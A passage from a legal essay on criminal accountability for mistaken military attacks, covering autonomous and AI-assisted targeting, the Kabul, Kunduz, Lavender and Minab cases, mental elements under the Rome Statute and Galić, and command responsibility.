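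Sari contrasts the Harpy with a weapon modelled on Israel's SPICE-250 bomb, which uses image recognition. In his hypothetical mission, the weapon searches for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and divides its attack among them. The weapon would rely on visual features learned from pictures, which are only proxies for the facts that make a vehicle a lawful target.

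The ICRC maintains that people must make the legal judgements themselves. Since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, they must judge every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and period of operation. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the targets, area and duration, which would make it more realistic to judge strikes in advance. Sari replies that nobody can classify an object before a person or machine has found it. He argues that the ICRC's position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion that some scholars accept but the ICRC does not.

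He would instead ask whether the machine can do its part to the standard the law requires of people. In his view, a weapon that does not fire when its confidence is too low implements the rules on doubt. If operators could feasibly verify targets with more confidence than the machine, Article 57 would require them to do so, other things being equal. But it would not require their involvement if the military disadvantage of the delay far outweighed the added protection.

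Sari's argument about timing is convincing, but his answer on doubt depends heavily on calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. If the scores stay high when snow blurs the image, the weapon will not hold fire, although a person looking at the same image might hesitate. Sari accepts that the answer depends on the technology and the circumstances. Limits on area and duration are therefore sensible even on his reading of the law, because they keep the weapon closer to the conditions in which its developers tested it.

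The same timing problem affects proportionality, since nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders until the weapon has chosen a target. The weapon could send its data to a person, make the estimate itself or call off the attack whenever civilians might be nearby. Consulting a person slows the attack, and current software is not good enough to make such judgements. Calling off the attack needs the least advanced technology, but it would make the weapon much less useful.

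### The Kabul drone strike

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. Three days later American forces, who had warnings of another attack, followed a white Toyota Corolla by drone for about eight hours. When it pulled into the courtyard of a house, they fired a missile at it. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

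Journalists, chiefly at The New York Times, later retraced his day with the help of his colleagues and his office's security cameras.

| What the watchers saw | What they took it to mean | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Toyota Corolla | The car in the warnings | One of the commonest cars in Kabul |
| Stops around the city | Contact with an Islamic State safe house | Ahmadi was collecting colleagues and a laptop on his way to work |
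| Men loading heavy containers | Explosives | Water to take home |
| A drive that ended a few kilometres from the airport | Preparation for an attack | Ahmadi lived there |

A target can show several suspicious signs and still probably be innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 such cars carried a bomb, and that each of the four signs was five times as likely with a bomber as with an ordinary driver. If the signs were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 625 and raise the probability of a bomb to about 38%. If two of them added no information, because the watchers were interpreting them in light of the others, the probability would be about 2%.

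The watchers also had strong reasons not to hesitate. If another bomb might have killed 170 people and a mistaken strike ten, counting only lives would favor striking at any certainty above about 6%, and 38% is well above that. But the law does not allow soldiers to attack a man who is probably a civilian merely because he might be very dangerous. The 6% figure also depends on a missile being the only way to stop the car.

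American commanders at first defended the strike, then admitted in mid-September that it had been a mistake. In November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, announced that his review had found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, communication failures, and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought viewers could easily have missed the child in real time. He recommended new procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike.

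Nothing made public suggests that the watchers' belief was dishonest, so the strike would probably pass a test that required only honesty. It is much less clear whether the belief was reasonable. People under pressure commonly misread evidence in this way, but the watchers had eight hours to consider what else the man might be loading into the car. Said recommended assigning a colleague to argue for the innocent explanation. If that safeguard was feasible after the strike, it may have been feasible before it, which bears on whether the watchers met their duty to verify. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot tell what the watchers knew or which checks they considered.

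In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the recommendations of two senior commanders, neither of whom had proposed punishing anyone. His spokesman attributed the strike to a breakdown in process, not to negligence or misconduct. It can be unfair to punish one person for a mistake that many people shared, but that does not show that each of them took reasonable care. *Mistakes in War* (2024) reports that after American forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, in 2015, the military also concluded that no war crime had occurred, but it disciplined sixteen service members.

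## Honest mistake, negligence, recklessness and war crime

The US military disciplined sixteen people for the Kunduz bombing but denied that it was a war crime. These positions are compatible because carelessness is enough for a reprimand, while a war crime requires a mental element such as intent or knowledge. If two officers bomb the same building, only one of them may be guilty of a war crime, depending on what each believed was inside.

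### From blameless mistake to intent

Suppose an officer approves the strike on the former ammunition warehouse, and it kills the displaced families inside. Her state of mind could fall anywhere on this scale.

| State of mind | What the officer does | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Blameless mistake | Studies recent images and live video, which show no sign of the families | Nothing |
| Negligence | Never opens a recent image on her desk that shows washing lines in the yard | A reprimand, loss of her post, or a court-martial for dereliction of duty |
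| Recklessness | Sees the washing lines, realises that families may well live there, and approves the strike without another look | A court-martial and, under some courts' rules, prosecution for a war crime |
| Knowledge | Knows that only families live there, but bombs the building to meet her quota of targets | Prosecution for a war crime |
| Purpose | Bombs the building in order to kill the families | Prosecution for a war crime |

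A negligent officer fails to recognise a danger they should have recognised, while a reckless officer recognises it and goes ahead. Gross negligence is a more serious lapse than ordinary negligence, but it doesn't require awareness of the danger either. American military law makes the distinction slightly less clear, because it can treat a killing through "culpable negligence", a disregard for foreseeable consequences, as involuntary manslaughter.

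Courts have to infer what a person was aware of. If the officer says she never noticed the washing lines, she is claiming she was negligent at worst. A screen recording that shows her zooming in on them for ten seconds would suggest recklessness.

### Intent and knowledge in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines two war crimes that might cover attacks on the wrong target. Article 8(2)(b)(i) prohibits "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and Article 8(2)(b)(ii) prohibits the same conduct against civilian objects.

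Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge as the mental element of crimes the International Criminal Court can try, unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends her conduct if she means to engage in it. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. She knows of a circumstance if she is aware that it exists.

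An officer who mistakes a school for a barracks meets only part of this test. She intends to launch the missile and to hit that building, but she is not aware that the building is civilian, a circumstance the crime requires. Article 32 leads to the same result, since it excludes criminal responsibility when a mistake of fact negates the mental element.

Article 32 doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. Even a foolish belief is a defence if the officer really held it, although judges are less likely to believe that she held an absurd one. A mistake about the law usually isn't a defence. If she knows that the building is a school but thinks she may bomb any school near a base, she still has the knowledge that the crime requires.

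ICC judges have disagreed about whether Article 30 covers recklessness. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2007, one chamber read it as covering people who foresee a risk and accept it. Another chamber rejected that reading in 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, and later judgments have required near certainty that the consequence will follow.

### "Wilfully" and the Galić judgment

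Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who "wilfully" makes civilians the object of an attack, and thereby causes death or serious injury, commits a grave breach, the protocol's term for its most serious violations. The ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets "wilfully" as including recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. The commentary excludes ordinary negligence.

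The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this interpretation in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. The trial judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. If a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The judges added that indiscriminate attacks may count as direct attacks on civilians. In 2006 the appeals chamber raised his sentence from 20 years to life.

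*Galić* is weaker authority on honest misidentification than this language suggests. The judges found that Galić had waged a campaign to terrorise civilians, so they did not have to decide whether a soldier who sincerely mistakes a school for a barracks commits a war crime. They also required that the attacker knew or should have known that the victims were civilians. "Should have known" sounds like negligence, which the same judgment excludes. A court applying *Galić* to a mistaken attack would have to resolve that tension.

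### Why the choice decides most mistaken attacks

Attackers who are mistaken about their target almost never intend to hit civilians or know that they are doing so, so a court that requires intent will acquit nearly all of them. If recklessness is enough to convict, the court has to ask how much risk they recognised and whether they had a good reason to take it.

Suppose the officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the warehouse holds ammunition and a 30% chance that it holds only families. She approves the strike even though it is not urgent and a drone could check again within the hour. At the ICC, she could argue that she did not know the building was civilian. Under *Galić*, she would be at serious risk of conviction because she recognised that possibility and accepted it.

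A rule that requires intent also rewards ignorance, because an officer who leaves an image unopened is safer from prosecution than one who opens it and sees something worrying. A recklessness rule would cover only *unjustified* risks. An officer who accepts a 5% chance of error to destroy a launcher that is about to fire on a city is not reckless. This limit is the reply to the main objection to such a rule, which is that every attack carries some risk of a mistake, so prosecutors could accuse almost any commander in hindsight.

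A second, harder objection is that an army may prefer not to measure how often its targeting software is wrong, because the result would be evidence that its commanders knew the risk. Courts can reduce this incentive by treating a deliberate refusal to find out as equivalent to awareness, as many national courts already do.

### Heller and Bo on machine errors

In their exchange about autonomous weapons, Kevin Jon Heller and Marta Bo disagree about whether accountability is worse for machine errors than for human ones. Heller starts from the premise that criminal law already leaves many deaths in war unpunished. A soldier who "attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no war crime if it turns out to be a bus, and neither does the operator of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions, as long as he did not suspect that it might.

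Bo agrees that this is the present situation but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it to laws aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will, and the belief that some number of mistakes is unavoidable. Drawing on *Mistakes in War*, she also describes how the people who prepare a strike can each conclude that someone else was at fault. The analyst may feel that the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate, while the commander trusted the estimate.

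Heller's next premise is that if nobody meant an autonomous weapon to hit civilians or knew that it would, its users are in the same legal position as the soldier with the bus. Bo replies that AI spreads control over an attack among many people, who may have done their work years apart. It may be unclear who launched the attack in the legal sense, and if the model is opaque, a prosecutor may be unable to prove whose act caused the deaths. In the soldier's case, a court can examine the belief of at least one person.

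He also expects autonomous weapons to misidentify targets less often than people do. Bo considers this unproven. States have not agreed on what error rate is acceptable, and there are few statistics on human mistakes for comparison. Many states also acknowledge that it is hard to train software to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering.

Heller concludes from these premises that an accountability gap for machines is a concern only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist" with human soldiers. Whether it is larger depends on how many attacks the machines make possible. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks, 5% hit the wrong target, and nobody is criminally responsible for 80% of those mistakes. That leaves 40 mistakes for which no one can be convicted. If autonomous weapons are wrong only 2% of the time but nobody is responsible for 95% of their mistakes, 1,000 attacks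 leave 19 such mistakes, and Heller is right. If the same weapons allow an army to carry out 4,000 attacks, the number rises to 76.

Bo expects the mental element for such crimes to shift from intent towards knowledge and risk. Since people will increasingly supervise machines, she also expects more cases about omissions, such as failing to stop an attack. But she worries that courts will blame whoever was closest to the weapon. In some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

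That worry applies to her own approach. An operator who has heard that a program is wrong one time in ten knows there is a risk, but he may not have chosen the program or the pace of work. A recklessness test would be fair to him only if the court also asked who could have reduced the risk. Bo wrote in 2025 that no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system.

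### Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles a target and fires from its side, attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew meant to attack an Afghan intelligence building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The American commander in Afghanistan described the sequence of errors in November 2015, and US Central Command released its investigation the following April.

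The crew had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops on the ground, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. The electronics failed in flight, so the aircraft could not transmit video or exchange messages with headquarters. The crew then thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved about eight miles away, which made their targeting equipment less accurate. When they entered the intelligence building's coordinates, the sensors pointed to an open field. They looked for a large building nearby that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital.

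Back in their original orbit, the crew entered the coordinates again. The equipment now pointed to the correct building, but they trusted the description instead. A minute before firing, they gave headquarters the hospital's coordinates. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not realise that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The attack began at 02:08. MSF telephoned at 02:20 to say that its hospital was under fire, but headquarters did not understand the mistake until 02:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing.

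The military disciplined sixteen people over the attack, including a general. Some lost their commands, and others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. None faced a court-martial. Central Command acknowledged that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but said that nobody had known the building was a hospital and that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. MSF objected that a lack of intent does not settle whether an attack was a grave breach.

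MSF had a good legal argument, because *Galić* extends grave breaches to recklessness, but the evidence is less favourable. A prosecutor would have to show that someone in the crew realised from the conflicting coordinates that the building might be civilian and fired anyway. The known facts are at least as consistent with the crew having fixed on its first impression, which would be negligence. The 17 minutes after MSF's call are a separate question, because an officer who understood the call and let the firing continue would no longer have been making an honest mistake.

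Central Command's explanation also doesn't account for why no one was court-martialed. Dereliction of duty requires only negligence, so the law allowed the military to consider a trial on that charge despite the lack of intent, but the military chose administrative penalties instead.

### Lavender in Gaza

The clearest example of a risk measured in advance comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved the list for wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 10% of them wrong. One officer, whom Bo quotes from the report, said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

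The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If they did, the 10% figure applies to a list of leads, not to the people the army attacked. No court has tested either account.

If the magazine's account is accurate, officials knew of the risk because they had measured it. A known error rate does not by itself amount to recklessness, because no army can eliminate mistakes. Recklessness also depends on whether the risk was justified, and it would be difficult to justify for low-ranking suspects whom the army attacked at home, as +972 reported, if a longer check was feasible. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about eight days.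 It is unknown whether ten-minute checks would have caught many errors, but a review that mainly checked a person's sex could have caught almost none.

An average error rate can also hide much larger risks for some names. If four-fifths of the names had a 5% chance of being wrong and the rest had a 30% chance, the overall rate would still be 10%. An officer who approved someone from the second group would be taking six times the risk of one who approved someone from the first.

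A prosecutor at the ICC might try to avoid the problem of recklessness by considering the attacks together. If each of 100 approvals has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, it is virtually certain that at least one is. The official who approves the whole list would then be aware that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the official believed the target of each attack was a militant, and knew only that some names were wrong, not which ones. The defence has the better reading of the present text, because Article 8(2)(b)(i) requires that civilians be the intended object of an attack. Under *Galić*, the prosecutor would not need the argument about the whole list.

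The magazine also reported that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant. Officers would foresee those deaths, so their legality depends on proportionality, not on whether the program identified the right person.

### Minab

American officers apparently struck the school in Minab because an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency record listed it as part of the naval base next door. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that the strike violated distinction, because the building was a school, and that failing to verify the old record separately violated the duty to take precautions. But as Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) points out, not every violation of the laws of war is a war crime. *When Intelligence Fails* finds a war crime unlikely here, since nobody involved in the targeting appears to have known that the building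 was a working school.

The analysis's reasoning on war crimes is stronger for the ICC than for other courts. It says that a war crime must be committed wilfully and uses Article 30 to define the word, but under *Galić* "wilfully" also covers recklessness. Another commentary in Just Security quotes an open letter from legal experts, which argued that Minab could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. According to the commentary, the first question is whether it was unreasonable to rely on the old intelligence, and that question is still open.

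According to *When Intelligence Fails*, a more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the accused intended to hit a school.

According to the analysis, the charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so a prosecutor could not bring it against a civilian analyst who left the record unchanged. The prosecutor would also have to connect the failure to a particular person. The analysis describes the error as systemic, because a military lawyer who reviewed the target using the same old record would not have discovered the problem. If each office reasonably relied on the one before it, there may be nobody to convict.

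The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further in September 2026. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) quotes the mission's report, which finds "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime by the United States, because it was an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or civilian objects. The report, which also covers Iran's repression of its own citizens, draws on satellite images, photographs, video and interviews with 73 people. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) says the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile.

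The mission found more than negligence. It found that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said American forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not adequately verified it. It also considered public statements in which American leaders, including the president and the defense secretary, dismissed their legal obligations, The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* reports.

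The mission and *When Intelligence Fails* disagree partly about law and partly about evidence. The mission applied the Geneva Conventions and customary law, so Article 30 did not bind it. Both accounts describe a serious failure to verify the target, but the mission infers that the Americans recognised the danger, whereas the *Just Security* analysis finds no sign that anyone knew what the building was. Both could be right, because a person can recognise a risk that the target is wrong without knowing that it is.

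The mission's inference is the weakest part of its case. It attributes awareness to "the United States", but a criminal court would need to know which person was aware. One official may have known that target records were often out of date, and another may have approved the strike without knowing this. Their combined knowledge does not make either of them reckless. Political leaders' dismissive statements are evidence of their attitude to civilian harm, but not evidence that anyone suspected this building was a school.

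The choice of crime is also open to question. An indiscriminate attack is usually one that the attackers do not, or cannot, direct at a specific military objective. By the mission's own account, the attackers at Minab aimed at one building and hit it. The mission's defenders could reply that attackers who have not checked whether a building is military are not meaningfully directing the attack at a military objective. The ICRC's study of customary law lists indiscriminate attacks that harm civilians as a war crime, but the Rome Statute does not list them separately.

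An *Opinio Juris* article calls the mission's analysis unconvincing, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, reads the finding as a reckless failure to verify the target and thinks the mission could have said more to support it. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a conviction requires.

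The White House and the State Department rejected the report by criticizing the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. His claim, if true, would rebut an accusation of intent but not one of recklessness.

American files probably contain evidence that could settle the question. Investigators would need to know whether the officers who used the record could see how old it was, whether anyone had warned them about this site, and whether anyone saw images showing that the building was a school. Three missiles hit the compound, so it also matters whether anyone learned that children were inside in time to stop the later ones.

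Lawfare argues that the inquiry should also consider whether Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection contributed to the attack. Commanders had warned that the cuts would increase the risk of misidentification, so some people knew of the general danger. A court would still have to decide whether that knowledge is enough, or whether the accused must have suspected that this particular building was civilian.

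It is unclear which court would decide. The ICC is not currently an option because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, as the Canadian law scholar Heidi Matthews notes in the Tehran Times article *AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war*. An American court-martial could hear a dereliction charge, but only if the military chose to bring one.

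## When commanders are responsible

A commander can be criminally responsible for a mistaken attack in two ways. She can be liable for her own decision, such as sending a particular weapon to search a particular valley. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she can also be liable for crimes by her subordinates that she fails to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute, which defines this doctrine, applies "in addition to other grounds" of liability, so a prosecutor can charge both.

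### The commander's own decision

Courts judge a commander who orders an attack by much the same rules as the soldier who carries it out. She has the same duty to verify targets, and the ICC would require the same intent and knowledge. But with an autonomous weapon, she decides to attack some time before the weapon finds its individual target.

That delay may help her defence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous cyber weapons, points out that it lets a commander disclaim knowledge of the system's specific actions. But a court can still ask what she knew at launch about how the weapon would behave in that place. If she sent it to a bus station knowing that it could not tell buses from troop carriers, it hardly matters that she did not know which bus it would hit.

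In *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Kuwali suggests that commanders should be responsible if they authorise an autonomous weapon without appropriate human control or supervision. This assigns fault correctly but does not settle what the commander must have known or intended. Prosecutors who cannot prove intent may turn to command responsibility, which can require less knowledge.

### The elements of command responsibility

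Article 28 first requires a superior and subordinates. A military commander must have had "effective command and control", or effective authority and control, over the forces involved. Rank without real power over them is not enough.

Those forces must also have committed a crime that the court can try. An unlawful attack does not qualify if nobody who carried it out had the necessary mental element. If a crew honestly mistakes a school for a barracks, its commander is not liable for the attack under Article 28, however badly she supervised the crew.

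The third element is knowledge, for which the rules differ.

| Rule | What the superior must have known |
|---|---|
| Statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | "Knew or had reason to know" of the crime |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a breach was happening or coming |
| Rome Statute, military commanders | "Knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" |
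| Rome Statute, civilian superiors | "Knew, or consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crime |

Finally, the commander must have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within her power to stop the crimes, punish them or refer them for investigation. Preventing and punishing crimes are separate duties. In a passage quoted by the Case Matrix Network, judges held that a superior who knew a crime was coming and let it happen "cannot make up for his failure to act by punishing the subordinates afterwards". Article 28 also requires that the crimes result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, although the same judges required no causal link under the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute.

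In 2018, appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba of crimes that his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. According to the court's summary of their reasoning, the duty to act does not require a commander to take every conceivable measure. To convict, judges must identify what the commander should have done in the circumstances, not just list things he might have done.

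Article 87 of Additional Protocol I also imposes duties that apply before any crime occurs. It requires states to make commanders prevent and report breaches and ensure that their troops know the rules. A commander who neglects these duties breaks the law of war, but The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* warns against confusing such a breach with a crime under the Rome Statute.

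### How much warning a commander needs

The modern case law begins with the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops committed atrocities in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. The American commission that tried him thought it "absurd" to call a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers had murdered someone. But it held that a commander could be criminally liable if such crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and stop them.

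Appeal judges at the ICTY, the Yugoslavia tribunal, considered that precedent in 2001, in a case about the Čelebići prison camp. They concluded that customary law imposed no general duty on commanders to know everything their subordinates did. A commander who fails to set up a monitoring system may face discipline, but is not necessarily guilty of a crime. To be guilty, she must have had some information that should have prompted her to inquire, such as a report that soldiers were violent or had been drinking before a mission.

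The information only had to be available to the commander, so leaving a report unopened is no defence. The judges also thought a court could presume that a superior knew if she had the means to find out and deliberately did not.

IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a digest from the body that took over the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals' remaining work, shows how later judges refined the test. Pavle Strugar commanded Yugoslav forces that shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in 1991. His trial judges found he had known beforehand of a "real and obvious prospect" of unlawful shelling, but thought the risk had to be stronger. The appeal judges disagreed in 2008, requiring only information alarming enough to justify further inquiry into whether his troops would commit crimes.

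In the case of Milorad Krnojelac, a prison commander, the judges held that knowing guards beat prisoners did not give him reason to know that they tortured them. Torture also requires a prohibited purpose, so he had to have some information, however general, pointing to that purpose. By the same reasoning, a report that soldiers often hit the wrong buildings does not by itself warn a commander that they are attacking civilians intentionally or recklessly.

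Article 28's "should have known" standard appears to demand more of military commanders than the Čelebići test does. The ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues against requiring actual knowledge, which would be, in law professor Roger Clark's words, "an invitation to the commander to see and hear no evil". A commander who never asks for error reports could fall within Article 28 but might escape the Čelebići test because she had no warning.

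Bemba's case did little to clarify how far "should have known" extends. A speaker at the International Criminal Court's appeal hearing pointed out that the trial judges had convicted him on actual knowledge and found it "unnecessary" to use the lower standard. According to a critique published by the International Justice Monitor, the pre-trial judges had earlier interpreted the phrase by drawing on a Yugoslavia tribunal ruling that had already been overturned on appeal.

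### The wrong test for Minab

Under Article 28, the test for the officers who commanded the forces at Minab would be whether they knew or should have known of the violation. *When Intelligence Fails*, the Just Security analysis of the Minab strike, describes the article as holding commanders to the test for civilian superiors, which requires that they knew of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

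The difference could matter because an officer who receives no specific warning about a school has not consciously disregarded one. But a prosecutor could argue that he should have known old target records are dangerous, at least since 1999, when American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

Correcting the test probably does not change the analysis's conclusion, because Article 28 also requires that subordinates committed a crime. If nobody in the targeting chain knew that the building was a school, nobody committed the Rome Statute crime of intentionally attacking civilians. The commander is then not responsible under Article 28, even if he should have known that the record was unreliable.

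Other courts might find a crime more easily, because *Galić* extends the crime of attacking civilians to recklessness. But under the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, the commander must have had information that put him on notice. A prosecutor cannot simply combine the tribunal's looser standard for the subordinate's state of mind with the Rome Statute's looser standard for the commander's.

The civilian test could still apply to some officials, though perhaps not to the defense secretary. He is a civilian, but Article 28 treats anyone "effectively acting as a military commander" as a commander, and he sits in the chain of command between the president and the generals.

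### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

The elements of command responsibility are hard to apply to an autonomous weapon. Article 87 refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control, and a weapon is not a person. Article 28 uses the broader word "forces", which could include weapons, since people speak of nuclear or missile forces. But it also requires those forces to have committed crimes, and a machine cannot commit a crime because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. Command responsibility therefore applies only if an operator or another human subordinate has committed a crime.

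Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), would extend command responsibility to autonomous weapons. Commanders would be liable if they knew or should have known that "a system under their control" would probably commit violations and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. A commander who deployed a weapon with serious, foreseeable targeting defects could be guilty of a war crime. Mako thinks this would encourage commanders to examine and monitor their weapons and would not require a new treaty.

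Earlier in the same article, however, he writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it assumes that commanders have effective control over their subordinates. Control may be the easier problem to solve. Before launch, a commander can limit a weapon's targets, area and flight time more precisely than she can limit a soldier's choices. After launch she may have no control, but a court could ask whether she should have sent a weapon she could not recall.

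The duty to punish could also be adapted. Since punishing a drone would be useless, a commander can instead ground it, report the fault and have its software corrected.

The requirement that a subordinate commit a crime is much harder to drop. Judges in the Rwanda tribunal's Bagilishema case held that it would be unfair to convict someone under a form of responsibility that international law has not clearly defined. Treating a software error as a crime would create such a form. It would also produce an odd result at the ICC. An officer who carelessly mistakes a school for a barracks and shells it herself is not guilty of attacking civilians, because she lacks the required knowledge, but she could be guilty if her drone made the same mistake and she should have expected it.

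Supporters of applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons could argue that an officer who gives up the chance to look at each target should take more care beforehand. That is a good reason to create a separate offence of negligently deploying a weapon, with its own definition and penalty, but not to convict the officer as though a subordinate had committed a war crime.

Malik and colleagues raise a further difficulty. A system acting at machine speed may generate no information that would put a commander on notice before it causes harm. A soldier who is likely to commit crimes may drink, make threats or abuse prisoners first. A drone may work normally for months and then fail the first time it snows. (The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes unpredictability central to his moral argument that nobody can fairly be blamed.)

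This objection is strongest the first time a weapon fails in a particular way. After a second or third such failure, the commander has incident reports, and she may have test results even before the first launch. Malik and colleagues argue that under the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, knowing what a system could do was not enough, but the appeal judges in Strugar accepted notice of a risk if it was alarming enough. The greater obstacle is that the tribunal required notice of possible crimes, and test results show only that errors are possible.

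### A loitering munition over desert and town

A loitering munition, such as the Harpy, is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a colonel has one that searches for rocket launchers, and a test report gives it a 5% false-identification rate. This means that the munition misidentifies 5% of civilian vehicles as launchers, not that 5% of its attacks hit the wrong thing.

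If the errors are independent and the munition passes *n* civilian vehicles before it reaches a launcher, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.95*ⁿ*.

| Where she sends it | Civilian vehicles it passes first | Chance that it attacks one |
|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 1 | 5% |
| The same desert when an aid convoy is crossing | 20 | 64% |
| A town | 60 | 95% |

The colonel can foresee a mistake over the empty desert but does not expect one. If recent images show almost no traffic and the launcher is about to fire on a city, she can reasonably accept the risk. She still has to take feasible precautions, and should require an operator to confirm the target by video if that can be done without losing it. She also has to keep her information current, because the convoy raises the risk more than twelvefold even though the weapon is the same.

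Over the town, she should expect the munition to kill civilians, since the chance that it does passes one half at the fourteenth vehicle. The munition can dive only once, so it can't destroy the launcher if it attacks something else first. This limits its chance of destroying the launcher to at most 5%. As the expected civilian harm grows, the expected military advantage therefore shrinks, and the attack becomes very hard to defend as proportionate. A prosecutor could also call the attack indiscriminate, because a weapon that will probably hit something else first is not meaningfully directed at the launcher.

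The commander must change the plan. She could raise the munition's threshold, wait until the launcher leaves town, require an operator's approval or use another weapon. If none of these is feasible, she must call off the attack.

Whether the commander commits a crime by going ahead depends on the charge. She hopes to hit the launcher, so she could deny directing an attack against civilians. A charge of launching a disproportionate attack fits better, because it concerns what she knew the attack would cause. Her lawyer might argue that a 95% chance of harming civilians falls short of the near certainty that ICC judges require. That argument weakens with each launch. If she sends three munitions over the town under the same conditions, the chance that none of them attacks a civilian vehicle is about one in 10,000.

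The commander may also be responsible for a subordinate's decision. This command responsibility can arise if she authorises the munition only for the desert and a captain sends it over the town. If he knows the error rate and the traffic, he may have committed a crime. In that case, she is liable if she should have known he would exceed his orders, for example because earlier reports showed him ignoring area limits, and failed to take a reasonable step such as locking the permitted area in the software. If she learns of the attack only afterwards, she must still refer it for investigation.

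If the captain never saw the test report and believed that the munition could recognise launchers reliably, he probably committed no war crime, so his commander has no command responsibility for one. But if she had the report and failed to pass it on, she may have been derelict in her duty, and a court-martial could try her for that.

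## When designers, data suppliers and manufacturers are responsible

The captain who sent a munition over a town without seeing its test report might not have launched it if the launch screen had shown the munition's error rate. The company that designed the screen chose what it would show, possibly years before the launch. Courts can in principle hold designers, data suppliers and manufacturers liable for such choices, but American courts have done so much more readily for cars than for weapons.

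### Choices that operators inherit

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that existing autonomous weapons, like the Harpy, select targets by matching sensor readings to a library of patterns that people have defined. She imagines a weapon that guards a military base against people as well as missiles. It looks for armed people near the base who show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or avoiding roads. In her scenario, villagers flee an attack by an armed group at night. They carry machetes for protection, cross the fields and keep walking when the lights and loudspeakers come on.

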